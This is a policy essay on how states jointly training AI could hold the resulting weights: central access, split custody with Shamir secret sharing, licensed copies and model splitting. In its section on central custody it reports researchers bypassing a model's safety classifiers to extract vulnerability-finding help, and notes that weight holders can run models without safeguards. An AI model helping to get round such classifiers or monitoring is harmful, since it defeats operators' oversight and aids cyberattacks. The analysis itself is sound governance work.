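# Who holds the model weights from a jointly run AI facility

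## What a jointly run AI facility produces and why the weights can leave it

A jointly run AI facility, or joint facility, is one or more data centres where several states together fund and control the training of AI models. The idea is often called "CERN for AI", after the European physics laboratory whose member states share the cost of particle accelerators. Such a facility among states that distrust one another exists so far only in proposals. It would produce a set of computer files, and the partners would have to decide who holds them.

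### From chips to a file

*Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim et al., 2024) lists three technical inputs to an AI model, which skilled people combine: data, algorithms and computing power. In rough outline, a language model starts as a very long list of more or less random numbers. A program feeds it a stretch of text, the model predicts the next token (a word or a piece of one), and the program compares the prediction with the actual next token. The program then works out how much each number contributed to the error and shifts every number slightly in the direction that would have reduced it. Thousands of chips repeat this over trillions of tokens, for weeks or months.

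When training ends, the electricity has been used and the chips are free for other work. The list of numbers remains, now far from random. These numbers are the model weights, which the Centre for Future Generations' *Beyond the binary* describes as "the fundamental numerical parameters that define a model's behavior". The weights, the model's code and suitable chips are enough to run the model.

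Running a model uses its weights without changing them. The chips multiply a user's question through the weights and produce an answer one token at a time. By a common rule of thumb, training takes about six arithmetic operations per weight for each token, and running takes about two. Training a model with a trillion weights on ten trillion tokens would then take about 6 × 10²⁵ operations, while a thousand-token answer would take about 2 × 10¹⁵, roughly thirty billion times fewer. Sastry and colleagues note that most AI computing nevertheless goes into running models, because so many people use them. Fine-tuning, the further training of a finished model, usually needs much less computing than the original run.

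### Why states might train together

Some states would join to get a copy of the model. *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* (2025) put the United States at about 75 per cent of the world's AI computing capacity, China at 15 and the European Union at 5, and proposed that mid-sized economies build frontier models (the most capable ones) in partnership. Uppsala University (2026) similarly argued that such states could avoid dependency without falling behind by pooling computing power, energy, talent and data.

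The other motive is restraint, which matters most to states that fear each other. A government worried about a rival's AI programme wants to know what the rival is training and to have some power to stop it, and in principle a shared site offers both. Belfield (2025), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, argues that a national project could hide the start of a large training run more easily than a joint one could. The partners in a joint project would have to tell each other when the run was due, how long it would last, how much computing power it would take and what data it would use.

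Chips suit the purpose because they are bulky and use a lot of power. Sastry and colleagues cite a cluster of 20,000 chips that Amazon's cloud business had announced. At eight chips to a machine and 10.2 kilowatts a machine, it draws more than 25 megawatts, excluding cooling. Nobody could remove its 2,500 machines from a building unnoticed. A chip doing the partners' joint work also cannot do one partner's private work at the same time, so a state that commits chips to the joint facility has fewer left for a secret run. Sastry and colleagues suggest that partners could raise their contributions gradually while watching one another. The larger the contributions, the less likely it is that any partner is also funding a second project of similar size. More speculatively, they suggest building controls into the hardware so that a large run could begin only after every party had approved it with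 a cryptographic signature.

All this restrains states only if they cannot train elsewhere. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) argues that chips with built-in checks could support a powerful international framework if another method verified that no large training runs were happening on other machines. Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026) therefore includes a draft treaty that bars members from training models above 10²⁷ operations without the project's approval. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) also relies on training ceilings, verified by tracking chips. The whole approach depends on the strongest models needing enormous, concentrated computing power. Belfield concedes that his proposals would be much less compelling if adding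 computing power stopped improving models or if developers learned to spread training across many sites.

The parties also need to trust the facility itself. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) considers a mutually trusted data centre, perhaps a new one in a neutral country, and concludes that much of the hardware would be suspect by default. Any company in the chip supply chain might have introduced a vulnerability, and the parties could need years of joint work to satisfy themselves that none had.

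Sastry and colleagues accept that a CERN for AI might bring adversaries together. Belfield, who co-wrote that paper, thinks a joint project between the United States and China is neither feasible nor desirable, because the risks of espionage and model theft are too high. He would admit only American allies and reassure adversaries by sharing selected information about the project. If he is right, the states with the most to gain from restraining each other are also the least able to share a facility that holds the weights, because they distrust each other.

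### The size of the weights

A model with one trillion weights, also called parameters, takes up one terabyte if each weight is stored in one byte. That fits on a portable drive of the sort people buy to back up a laptop. Sending it to another building over a connection of ten gigabits per second would take about thirteen minutes.

The size of a real model is close to this estimate. Kimi K3, from the Beijing company Moonshot AI, has 2.8 trillion parameters, and its download is 1.56 terabytes (Willison, 2026, *moonshotai/Kimi-K3*). That is slightly more than half a byte per parameter, because the weights use a four-bit format, and four bits are half a byte (hfviewer, 2026, *Kimi K3, previewed*). Exactly half a byte each would give 1.4 terabytes, and the remainder is probably scaling factors and some parts at higher precision. Moonshot published the file on 27 July 2026, and *Moonshot AI Says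 Kimi K3 Is World's First Open-Source 3T-Class Model* (Lv, 2026) reports that users can download, modify and fine-tune it.

Making such a file costs far more than copying it, since a second copy costs about as much as the drive that holds it. *Certified Safe* (2024) put the cost of training the most capable models of its day at over $100 million, and expected it to reach $1 billion by 2027 if the trend held. Belfield's range for the same period is lower, $10 million to $100 million, because he charges each run only for its share of the chips' working life. He puts the total cost closer to $1 billion.

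Sastry and colleagues rate computing power high for both detectability and excludability, meaning how easily others can spot it and how easily its holder can keep them from using it. They rate a finished model low for detectability and medium for excludability. The medium rating seems fair, since an operator can keep a file private for years, but nobody can reliably recall a copy once it is out. A copy may need only a few dozen chips to run, so there would be few outward signs of it. The measures that make joint training credible do little to prevent or detect copying. A cryptographic start switch controls whether a training run begins, but not what happens to the resulting file. Inspectors who count the chips will get the same number whether or not someone has copied the weights between visits.

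### What else leaves a training run

The final weights are the most valuable thing a training run produces, though a partner could carry away a good deal besides.

| Output | What it is | How easily it copies |
|---|---|---|
| Intermediate checkpoints | Weights that operators save during training, partly so that a run can resume after a fault | As easily as the final weights; the files are of similar size or larger |
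| Code | The programs that define the model and carry out the training | More easily; the files are far smaller |
| Training data | The text, images and other material that the model learns from | Easily in principle, but it is bulky: ten trillion words at six bytes each fill sixty terabytes |
| Know-how | What the staff learn about which methods work, much of it unwritten | Slowly, from person to person, though no search at the gate will find it |

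Protection has to start well before the model is finished, because a late checkpoint may be nearly as capable as the final version. *Certified Safe* accordingly recommends regulation from early development onwards, partly to prevent theft. Developers also keep training finished models. The French company Mistral released the weights of its Large 4 model in October 2026, after three more weeks of training had raised its scores in coding and cyber defence (Stanciuc, 2026, *Mistral releases open weights for its 1 trillion-parameter Large 4 model*). A joint facility would soon hold many related files, and its founding agreement would have to specify which of them it covers.

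Weights can also leave a facility without what is needed to train a successor. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) found that none of sixteen notable releases of downloadable models came with the full data recipe that the Open Source Initiative, a standards body, asks for. A comment on *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* raises the possibility that partners in a joint facility could instead share methods and withhold weights. Intelsat, the international organisation behind the first global satellite communications network, shared all its technical information with members. An AI project could share only some of its own and give its founders encrypted pieces of the weights.

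Methods may be harder to keep secret than a single file. Sastry and colleagues recall that the US government tried and failed to restrict the RSA encryption algorithm in the 1970s. Staff seconded to the facility by partner states will go home knowing how to train a large model, even if they never touch the weights. That knowledge is less useful without chips, so the partners have one reason to care about computing power outside the project as well.

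### Ownership, custody and access

Ownership, custody and access are different, though people confuse them in everyday speech. Ownership is a legal right over the weights. Custody is physical and technical possession of them. Access is the ability to use the model, which a person can have through an interface without receiving the weights.

Forethought's plan assigns ownership, custody and access to different parties. The international organisation would own the models. The founding members would each hold an encrypted part of the weights. Countries outside the organisation that kept to its rules could buy restricted access. The plan concerns artificial general intelligence (AGI), which Forethought defines as AI that can do essentially all economically useful work more cheaply than people, but the same division would make sense for less capable models.

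People already commonly hold model weights they don't own, because anyone who downloads an open model does so. Willison recounts that Moonshot's licence for an earlier model, Kimi K2, required very large commercial users to display the model's name. Such a clause gives the owner grounds for a complaint but no way to take the weights back.

Users who have access to a model but don't hold its weights face a different risk, because their access can be suspended. RUSI's *Gatekeeping the Frontier* describes how a US government directive in June 2026 led the American company Anthropic to suspend access for all customers, because complying more selectively raised too many difficulties. The directive came three days after the company had launched its Fable 5 model. On 26 June, according to Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026), Anthropic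 said that it could release another model, Mythos 5, but only to a select group of large American companies and agencies. Fable 5, which by Anthropic's account has stronger safeguards than Mythos 5, was open to users worldwide by 1 July. Foreign customers had not caused the suspension and had no copy of the weights to use while it lasted, which matters to any government considering relying on access alone for its defence or hospitals.

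### Three kinds of defection

A partner defects when it breaches the joint arrangement to gain an advantage. Defection involving the weights can take three forms, and a safeguard against one may be useless against the others.

A partner might copy the weights and remove them without authorisation from the systems meant to hold them, which is called exfiltration. The original stays in place, so the other partners may never learn that a copy was taken. An honest partner, meanwhile, cannot easily prove that it has no copy. This is a negative claim, and *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025) lists the uneven burden of proof for such claims among the difficulties of verifying AI agreements.

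The host state, on whose territory all or part of the facility stands, could seize the weights. It has police and soldiers nearby and doesn't need stealth. Belfield would place the clusters in the United States and have the American national security community run their physical, cyber and personnel security. This would protect the weights well against outsiders, but it would put the host in charge of guarding them. Forethought worries about the case in which the United States "takes full control of the data centres after creating AGI". Its plan would put half the computing power in other member countries and give the leaders of every founding member a kill switch for the data centres. The switch would not stop the host from using a copy of the weights that it had already moved, in usable form, to its own chips.

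A partner with lawful access can misuse a model without stealing any files, by using it for something the agreement forbids, such as preparing a cyberattack. If partners work through an interface, the operator can watch their requests, but a request to find flaws in a program may look the same whether the sender means to repair them or exploit them. Chatham House reports, for example, that Anthropic first gave selected organisations access to Mythos so that they could fix vulnerabilities in their own systems, while others were anxious about who had the model because it seemed skilled at hacking. If a partner runs its own licensed copy, the operator cannot see the requests. Belfield proposes that inspectors monitor licensed bodies for copying and for fine-tuning that gives a model dangerous capabilities.

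### Four ways to arrange custody

The main proposals for holding jointly trained weights come down to four.

- **One central copy:** the facility keeps the weights, and the partners use the model through an interface.
- **Split custody:** the partners divide control of the weights so that several of them must cooperate before anyone can use the model.
- **Licensed copies:** an approved public or private body in each partner state, a licensed holder, keeps a copy under conditions and inspection.
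- **Open release:** the project publishes the weights for anyone to download.

Sastry and colleagues discuss central access and licensed copies. They would also consider publishing a model's weights where the risks appear low enough, perhaps once stronger models have overtaken it. They call the secure transfer of weights to licensed holders "an extremely challenging problem". Forethought proposes split custody "if technically feasible".

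Joint training clearly constrains a state that needs the shared chips to train its next model. It is much less certain to constrain a state that has already copied the last one. That depends on whether a partner could get the weights out, how long they would stay useful without the facility, and whether limits built into the model would survive a determined effort to remove them. If a copy is enough for a government's purposes, joint control of training will have shifted competition from training the model to possessing and using it.

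## Keeping one copy at the facility and giving partners access only

Belfield describes two ways the members of an American-led allied project could use the model they had paid for. The project could keep the weights and let users in every member state reach the model through an interface, or approved bodies in each state could hold copies. He says central access offers better information security and a lower risk of exfiltration and misuse. He does not choose between the two, and he expects that some members may want the weights, partly because running a model close to its users can be faster.

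He compares the second option to a uranium enrichment plant that ships fuel to power stations. By the same analogy, central access would be more like importing electricity. A state with fuel in its reactors can keep generating power for months after it falls out with its supplier, but imported electricity stops as soon as the neighbour cuts it off.

### What members would receive

Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis (2023), in *Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)*, propose a much stricter arrangement. Their consortium would be the only body in the world allowed to train advanced AI, and its members would ban all other training runs above a set size. It would have a single facility on neutral ground, perhaps in Singapore, with no internet connection. Members would share its outputs. At first these would be scientific results from specialised systems, for example in medicine, which the consortium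 would check for safety before release. General-purpose systems would come later. Hausenloy and colleagues mention member states deploying these and sharing the profits, but they do not settle whether a state would need its own copy to do so.

They are firmer about research findings, which the consortium would vet before passing them even to researchers in member countries. States could join without any access to its internal research, and the authors think economic benefits and greater safety would be reason enough. *Taking control* (2023) restates the plan, with the same isolated network, strict access policies and promise to distribute the benefits of safe systems around the world.

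An isolated facility cannot offer the kind of access Belfield has in mind, because a ministry in another country cannot query a machine that has no outside connection. The consortium would have to put a working copy on connected machines, which would give an attacker a way in, or have members bring their questions to the site. If it did neither, members would receive only the results its staff chose to release.

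Ho, Barnhart and colleagues (2023), in *International Institutions for Advanced AI*, put more weight on spreading the technology. Their Frontier AI Collaborative would be an international public-private partnership that develops advanced systems and helps poorer societies use them. They compare it to, among other things, the International Atomic Energy Agency's nuclear fuel bank, a reserve of reactor fuel for states whose usual supply fails. They write about both promoting access to AI and distributing it, and distribution could mean handing over the model files. They also warn that the Collaborative might be unable to distribute its systems widely, because the same system can be used for peaceful and harmful purposes. Giving partners access through an interface would ease that problem, since the operator could refuse some requests.

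More speculatively, Ho and colleagues suggest that access could reward states for joining a wider system of AI governance. The reward would work much better if the project could withdraw it from a state that broke the rules, which is another reason to give partners access through an interface rather than a copy of the weights.

### The case for a single copy

Every further copy of the weights needs its own guarded building, vetted staff and secure network. If each site had a 3 per cent chance of losing the weights in a given year, independently of the others, ten sites would have about a 26 per cent chance of at least one loss. These figures are illustrative, and the real risk could be higher because a foreign intelligence service would look for the weakest site.

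Good security is also hard to reproduce across sites. RAND, an American research institute, grades the protection of weights from SL1, which should stop amateurs, to SL5, which should stop the top-priority operations of the most capable states. Belfield wrote in 2024 that no AI company had reached SL3. He argued that full SL4 or SL5 protection would involve practices used at secret government sites, such as windowless rooms, bans on personal devices, and vetting of staff's finances and private lives. Hastings-Woodhouse (2025), in *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project*, cites RAND's finding that companies may be unable to prevent theft by a determined state without government help. One government, or a group of them, might achieve this level of security at one site, but it is optimistic to expect ten governments to achieve it equally well at ten sites.

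Keeping a single copy also makes the rule easier to enforce. If inspectors find the weights on any machine outside the facility, they have found a breach. If several partners hold licensed copies, inspectors must first work out whether the copy they found is permitted.

Central custody also lets the operator keep safeguards attached to the model. Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5, for example, share the same underlying model and differ in their safeguards, according to the company's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). Fable's safeguards include classifiers, smaller AI systems that check each exchange and block it if the request or answer looks dangerous. A customer can try to trick a classifier but cannot remove it, because the customer does not control the machines it runs on. Anyone who held the weights could run the model without the classifier.

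The operator can also repair safeguards after release. In June 2026 the US government learned that Amazon researchers had bypassed Fable's classifiers and got the model to identify software vulnerabilities. Anthropic trained a new classifier that blocks the technique in more than 99 per cent of cases, and deployed it before restoring the service. The new classifier also causes more false alarms during ordinary programming work.

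Logs help the operator find such problems. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) explains that the company keeps Fable customers' data for 30 days to study attempts to get round the safeguards. A joint facility could do the same, and could look for patterns across thousands of requests that would each seem harmless alone. Anthropic suspects that no company can yet make a model fully resistant to such attempts, and a partner could also use the model's answers to train its own model. Logs would still give the operator some chance of noticing either.

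Finally, the operator can withdraw access quickly. Anthropic received the government's directive at 5:21 p.m. Eastern time on 12 June and announced the same day that it was disabling both models. Nobody could withdraw Kimi K3 this way, because its weights are already on other people's machines.

Central custody is also easier to reverse than the alternatives. A project that keeps one copy can license or publish the weights later, but it cannot reliably get back copies it has already handed out. This is probably the best argument for central custody, especially just after training, when nobody yet knows everything the model can do.

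### What a partner without a copy can lose

Whoever runs the facility holds all these controls, and the host state can give the operator orders. The host state could cut a partner off, or keep the model for itself after the others had helped pay for it. Belfield expects the US government to be the main decision-maker in his project and to have the greatest access to its models. It would notify or consult the other members, who could object or leave. A member that left would not get the model. Britain and Canada similarly contributed research and scientists to the wartime Manhattan Project but did not get the bomb.

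The June directive barred every foreign national, including Anthropic's own foreign employees, from both models, whether they were inside or outside the United States. At a joint facility, an order with the same wording would shut seconded staff out of a model they had helped train. Anthropic said the letter gave no specific details of the security concern. The government lifted the controls after 18 days. The order shows that a host can cut off access within hours, but Bloomberg's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) called it unprecedented, so it is little guide to how often a host would do this.

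The European Union's experience of dependence was slower and less dramatic. Anthropic announced Mythos in April 2026 and said it could outperform people at finding and exploiting security flaws. In May, 30 members of the European Parliament called for the EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, to get access. Bloomberg's *Anthropic to Give Mythos to First EU Body Ahead of Wider Release* (2026) reported on 1 June that the company would give the agency access. A Commission spokesman confirmed only on 10 September that ENISA had Mythos 5 and was testing it, according to The New Indian Express' *EU's cybersecurity agency tests Mythos AI model after Anthropic grants access* (2026). This was five months after the announcement and more than three after the agreement in principle, according to The Next Web's *EU cybersecurity agency is now testing Mythos 5 and GPT-6 Astra*.

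Anthropic had offered ENISA access, but several things may have delayed it. Digital Watch's *Anthropic offers ENISA access to advanced AI security model* reported that the EU first had to set up a secure way of using the model, and Agence Europe's *Anthropic offers ENISA access to its Mythos model* described continuing talks about terms. The American directive then came less than two weeks after the agreement. When the government lifted it, Anthropic was still coordinating with officials over which foreign partners could have Mythos 5. It is unclear how much each of these contributed to the delay. By contrast, OpenAI gave ENISA access to GPT-6 Astra within about a week of the model's release on 3 September. Partners can therefore get access without the weights quickly if the company holding the model and that company's government are both willing.

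Mythos was Anthropic's model, and the EU had neither helped train it nor paid for its development. A member of a joint facility would have a much stronger claim to access, but it would be making that claim against a government rather than a company. Anthropic wants European customers, and since 2 August the Commission has been able to enforce the AI Act's obligations on developers of the most powerful models. A partner state would have no comparable authority over the host government.

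The host of a joint facility could also degrade its partners' access without cutting it off. Techzine reports that ENISA did not receive the newer Mythos 5.1, and The Next Web adds that neither the Commission nor Anthropic has said which configuration the agency is testing. A host could give its own agencies the latest model with few safeguards, offer partners an older or more restricted one, and put its own requests first when the chips were busy. Partners might find this hard to prove because they would see only the model's answers.

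Partners would also reveal information to the operator each time they used the model. If a defence ministry asked it to look for flaws in a military network, the operator would see from the logs which network the ministry was worried about and possibly what was wrong with it. A partner might therefore keep its most sensitive work off the joint model, even though that could be the work it most wanted a model for.

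Interruptions are especially harmful to cyber defence, because attackers can act while the service is down. The German Marshall Fund's *Frontier AI and Cybersecurity* describes AI tools that find vulnerabilities as a real advance for defenders, but only if access to them stays "reliable and uninterrupted".

### What could hold the host to its promises

The founding treaty could require the host to give notice before suspending a partner, submit disputes to arbitration and pay compensation if it lost. These terms would help in ordinary disputes and make a hasty official reconsider, but they would not stop a government that had decided to break them. The June directive took effect immediately, regardless of what Anthropic had promised its customers, and the company complied while publicly disagreeing. Even if a host paid compensation, that would not restore the partner's access to the model.

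Partners might be better protected if they control something the host needs. Belfield points out that American allies control much of the supply chain for advanced chips, including ASML in the Netherlands and TSMC in Taiwan. They could withhold these resources from a host that cheated, or start a project without it. He regards a separate project as very much second best, and he doubts that East Asian allies could replace American military protection. Withholding supplies would also mainly hinder the host's next model. A host that already has the current model could keep running it on chips it owns, and it might accept losing the supplies if it thought that model gave it a decisive lead.

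How strong a guarantee partners get from spreading data centres among several states depends on where the weights are. If the sites outside the United States in Forethought's plan had chips but no weights, a lockout would leave the partners with idle machines. If each site held a complete, usable copy, a partner could keep running the model after the host cut off its access. That would constrain the host as the partners want, but the project would no longer have a single copy, and each state with a site could take the weights for itself.

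Belfield has other reasons for preferring one location. Several sites would cost more, be harder to secure and monitor, and make it harder for the project to show that it was not running secret training. He cites an experiment in which training a fairly small model across separate sites took 1.7 to 2.3 times as long. The slowdown matters less for running a finished model, which can fit at one site. Hausenloy and colleagues would accept a network of fewer than ten labs, though they too expect it to make security and control harder.

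They suggest neutral ground, and favour somewhere like Singapore because it is stable, technically skilled and on good terms with both the United States and China. A small host could still seize the model, though it would be less likely to than a great power because it would have less to gain and more to fear from the other members' anger. But it would be less able to resist a great power that demanded the weights.

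The remaining option is to use shut-off switches. Partners could use Forethought's kill switches, and they could also require cryptographic approval for everyday use of the model, not just for starting a training run. The chips would then stop unless every partner renewed its approval each week. If the controls resisted tampering, a host that locked the others out would lose the use of those chips.

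Like the kill switches, these controls would not affect a copy that the host had already moved to other chips, and the host would physically control the facility while its engineers tried to bypass them. A partner that used its switch would also cut off its own access. If any one leader can stop the whole service, each member has to worry that any other founding government, as well as the host, might do so.

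Switches might therefore deter a host that had not yet made a private copy of the weights. If the host made a copy before breaking the agreement, neither switches, a treaty nor the threat of losing future chips would restrain it. To restrain such a host, the partners would have to ensure that it could not use the file on its territory without their cooperation.

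## Splitting the weights so that no state can use them alone

In January 2026, the philosopher Will MacAskill published Forethought's plan for an "Intelsat for AGI", in which each founding member would hold an encrypted part of the weights. Decrypting the weights would require two thirds of the founders to agree, if that is technically feasible.

MacAskill wants the split mainly to guard against seizure by the United States, and ordinary security would have to keep outsiders away from the weights. He presents the details as a best guess and expects many to be wrong. The draft treaty at the end of his note mentions neither the split nor the kill switches, so he has not had to specify how either would work.

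### Who could unlock the weights

The nine founders would be the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia, New Zealand, the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany. Two thirds of nine is six, so any six founders could unlock the weights. Of the 84 possible groups of six, 28 leave out the United States. Any four founders could block an unlocking, because only five would remain. The United States would need five partners to unlock the weights and three to keep them locked.

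Under the plan's voting rules, the other members could not approve deploying a model or releasing its weights without the United States. Both count as major decisions, which need two thirds of the votes as well as two thirds of the founders, and the United States would have 52 per cent of the votes. Six allies could decrypt the weights together, but they could not win the vote needed to authorise it. MacAskill does not discuss this mismatch. In a crisis the cryptography would probably matter more than the voting rule, since six governments that hold enough of the key could use it without anyone's permission.

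China could join only as a non-founding member and would hold no part of the weights. The split would therefore restrain the United States only through eight countries, all friendly to it. That may satisfy the eight, but a Chinese government worried about American use of the model would have to hope that at least four of them refused.

### How threshold secret sharing works

Forethought's *An international project to develop AGI*, the newsletter version of the plan, suggests in a footnote that the founders could use Shamir's secret sharing or something similar. Adi Shamir published this form of threshold secret sharing in 1979. It divides a secret into n shares so that any k of them recover it and fewer than k reveal nothing.

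The simplest version relies on the fact that two points fix a straight line. Suppose the secret is 7, and any two of three people should be able to recover it. Someone picks a random number, say 3, and writes down the line

f(x) = 7 + 3x (modulo 11)

where "modulo 11" means keeping only the remainder after dividing by 11. The first person gets f(1), which is 10. The second gets f(2), which is 13 and so becomes 2. The third gets f(3), which is 16 and becomes 5. The secret is the value of the line at x = 0.

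The first two people can recover the secret by comparing their shares. The value goes from 10 at x = 1 to 2 at x = 2, a change of −8, which is 3 modulo 11. Going back one step from 10 gives the secret, 7, at x = 0. The second and third people also find a step of 3, and going back two steps from 2 gives −4, which is also 7 modulo 11. For the first and third people, the value changes by −5 over two steps, from 10 to 5. That is 6 modulo 11, so each step is 3, and going back one step from 10 again gives 7.

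A person with only one share learns nothing about the secret. The holder of the 10 knows that if the secret were 0 the slope would be 10, if it were 1 the slope would be 9, and so on. Each of the eleven possible secrets fits exactly one slope, and all the slopes were equally likely. A faster computer would not help, because the share does not contain the answer.

For six founders out of nine, the line becomes a curve with five random coefficients:

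f(x) = s + a₁x + a₂x² + a₃x³ + a₄x⁴ + a₅x⁵ (modulo a very large prime)

Six points fix this curve and therefore the secret s. Five points leave every possible secret equally likely.

On paper, splitting the weights is far more secure than keeping full copies. If each of the nine founders had a 3 per cent chance of having its share stolen in a given year, independently of the others, the chance of a thief getting six or more shares would be about one in 18 million. With ten full copies at the same risk, the chance of at least one theft would be about one in four. In practice the thefts would not be independent, because the founders might well keep their shares on the same model of device with the same flaw.

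The founders can also replace the shares without changing the secret. In the small example, adding 4x to the line turns the shares into 3, 10 and 6, which still give 7. A thief who stole one share before the change and another after it would have two points from different lines. A founder that loses its share can get a new one in much the same way, as long as six good shares survive. If four are gone, nobody can recover the secret. Four founders could therefore destroy a model they thought too dangerous to keep by deleting their shares, provided no unencrypted copy existed.

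Shamir's method could also give the United States the veto it has in the voting rules. The project could split the secret into two random-looking numbers that add up to it, give the United States one of them, and share the other among the eight allies so that any five could recover it. Unlocking would still take six founders, but one would have to be the United States. Washington might insist on this. The allies then could not use the model if the United States locked them out, though the United States still could not use it alone.

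### Sharing a key or sharing the weights

MacAskill's wording could describe two different arrangements. In the simpler one, the project encrypts the whole file and splits the key among the founders. A typical key is 32 bytes, so the shares would fit on a slip of paper, and all nine countries could keep copies of the encrypted file without much risk. But this protection ends at the first use, because once six founders have combined their shares, anyone with the key and the file can decrypt the weights and keep them, even if the shares are later taken back.

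The founders could instead split the weights themselves into shares. With Shamir's method, each share is as large as the original, so a one-terabyte model split into nine shares would take up nine terabytes. But the founders may never have to reassemble the weights, because some calculations can run directly on the shares.

Either way, somebody has to create the shares, and training ends with unencrypted weights in the memory of the training chips. The founders can generate a key jointly so that none of them ever knows all of it, but the operator could still copy the weights before encrypting them. So MacAskill's plan would need inspectors or trusted equipment at the facility from the first checkpoint onwards.

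### The model has to run somewhere

Splitting the weights protects them in storage, but the model has to run to be useful. To answer a question, a chip has to multiply numbers by the weights, and in an ordinary data centre it needs the actual weights in its memory to do so. The state hosting the machine may be able to read them there, and so may staff who handle the decrypted file.

This matters because the founders will probably want the model running day and night for their scientists, companies and ministries, rather than unlocked once a year for a few hours under guard. The weights would then be in the clear almost all the time, half of them or more on American machines, and the two-thirds rule would protect little except the backups. The partners can deal with this in four ways: divide the model between sites, calculate on shares, calculate on encrypted data, or use hardware that hides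 the weights from its operator.

### Dividing the model between sites

A neural network consists of layers, and each layer turns a list of numbers into another list for the next one, so different parties can hold different layers. *Scaling Shared Model Governance via Model Splitting* (Martic, Leike and colleagues, 2018) describes an arrangement in which one party, Alice, holds the first layer and another, Bob, holds the rest. Alice runs an input through her layer and sends the result to Bob, who finishes the calculation. In training, Bob also sends back the corrections Alice needs to adjust her layer. Neither holds the whole model at any point, even during training, so the operator has no complete file to copy before encryption.

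Splitting the model requires no more computation than usual, but sending messages between sites takes time. If a model passes 8,192 numbers between layers at two bytes each, each site sends about 16 kilobytes to the next for every token. That is very little data, but an answer requires many such transfers. With nine sites and 50 milliseconds a hop, a 1,000-token answer would take seven and a half minutes. Existing systems are somewhat faster over ordinary networks. *Unextractable Protocol Models* (Long, Hewa Koneputugodage and colleagues, 2026) reports that one of them, Petals, has reached about six tokens a second with a 70-billion-weight model.

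The two-thirds rule is harder to reproduce. If each of the nine founders held one ninth of the layers, all nine would have to take part, and any one of them could stop the model. To let any six run it, the project would have to give each piece to several founders. Each group of five would have to lack a different piece, which the other four founders would all hold. There are 126 groups of five, so the project would need 126 pieces, and each founder would hold 56 of them. Five founders acting together would then have 125 of the 126 pieces, or more than 99 per cent of the model if the pieces were equal in size, whereas five of Shamir's shares reveal nothing.

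So the safety of dividing a model depends on how difficult it is to replace a missing piece.

### How much retraining replaces a missing piece

Martic and colleagues, who worked at Google DeepMind (then called DeepMind), tested this by trying to repair damaged models. They trained a model, reset one part to random numbers and measured how much training it took to restore the original performance. Their imaginary thief had everything except the missing part, including all the training data or the simulator in which an agent had learned. They defined the difficulty as

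retraining steps needed ÷ original training steps needed

for the fastest method available. A result of 0 would mean that the missing part was worthless as protection, and 1 that the thief might as well start again.

The researchers used two image classifiers, AlexNet and ResNet50, and three agents that learned to play games by trial and error. They tried retraining the whole model, starting from its damaged state, and training only the missing part. On one agent they tried two further variations, which did not help. They ran most experiments three times with different random numbers, and those on the A3C agent ten times.

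The table gives the median cost of full recovery by the cheaper of the two main methods.

| Model | Missing part | Weights missing | Cost of full recovery |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | First layer | 34,944 | 39% |
| AlexNet | Largest layer | 16,781,312 | 41% |
| ResNet50 | First layer | 9,536 | 35% |
| ResNet50 | A block near the end | 6,039,552 | 36% |
| A3C, playing Atari games | First layer | 8,192 | 66% |
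| A3C | Largest layer | 1,179,648 | 33% |
| A3C | Output that estimates the score | 512 | 11% |

The number of weights had little effect on how hard a layer was to replace. In A3C, the first layer was twice as hard to replace as a layer with 144 times as many weights. Martic and colleagues also made AlexNet's layers 50 per cent wider or narrower and found no significant difference in difficulty, although the widest version had about seven times as many weights as the narrowest.

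A layer's location mattered most in A3C, where layers near the input were harder to replace. Every later layer depends on the first one's output, so resetting the first layer gives the rest of the model nonsense to work with. The type of model also mattered. ResNet50, like language models, has skip connections, which carry a layer's input around it and add it to the output, so a bad layer does less harm. ResNet50 regained 80 per cent of its original progress with at most about a tenth of the training it had first taken to reach that level.

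The agents were generally harder to repair than the classifiers because a damaged agent also stops producing useful experience to learn from. Another agent, Rainbow, keeps a store of past games. With the old store, full recovery took between 39 and 52 per cent of the original training, depending on the layer. Without it, full recovery took about 70 per cent.

Martic and colleagues report that full recovery takes about 40 per cent as much training as the original run in many settings. I would not rely much on the exact figure. ResNet50 needed about the same amount of retraining whichever part was missing, which is odd if the figure measures how hard that part is to replace. The training schedule may explain some of this. The researchers cut the learning rate, which sets how far each step moves the weights, to its final value after 20,000 batches in retraining and 45,000 in the original run.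 Performance often jumps at such a cut. They also warn that much faster methods probably exist, so their figures are upper limits on the difficulty.

Martic and colleagues also gave the thief less information than a real partner would have. A founder that runs layers 1 to 20 sees what it sends to layer 21 and, if it also runs layer 30, sees the output of layer 29. With enough of these pairs, it could train a substitute for layers 21 to 29 without having to infer what they do from the final answers alone. They mention this possibility but did not test it.

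Even a cost of 40 per cent of the original training run would not deter every state. If that run cost $1 billion, a government might pay $400 million for a model that its rivals couldn't switch off. But it would again need a large cluster, which inspectors might notice. At Martic's rate, replacing a missing part of a model trained with 10²⁷ operations, the ceiling in Forethought's draft treaty, would take about 4 × 10²⁶ operations and so would need no approval. Repairing a model trained with ten times as many would exceed the ceiling.

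### What later work has added

Research on language models has mostly confirmed that the location of the missing weights matters. *Anatomical Heterogeneity in Transformer Language Models* (2026) removed each of the 30 layers of a 135-million-weight model in turn. Removing layer 11 raised the model's error measure by 63,419 per cent, but removing any one of ten other layers made little or no difference. A founder that held one of those ten would have almost no leverage over its partners.

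Middle layers are sometimes easy to replace. *All is Not Lost* (Blagoev, Ersoy and Chen, 2025) describes a way to keep training a model when machines fail. The method replaces a lost group of middle layers with a weighted average of the groups on either side, then continues training. This worked on models of up to 1.5 billion weights. The first and last groups have only one neighbour each, so they needed special preparation before the failure. A project that divided its model would want several founders to share control of these end layers, not just the founder listed first.

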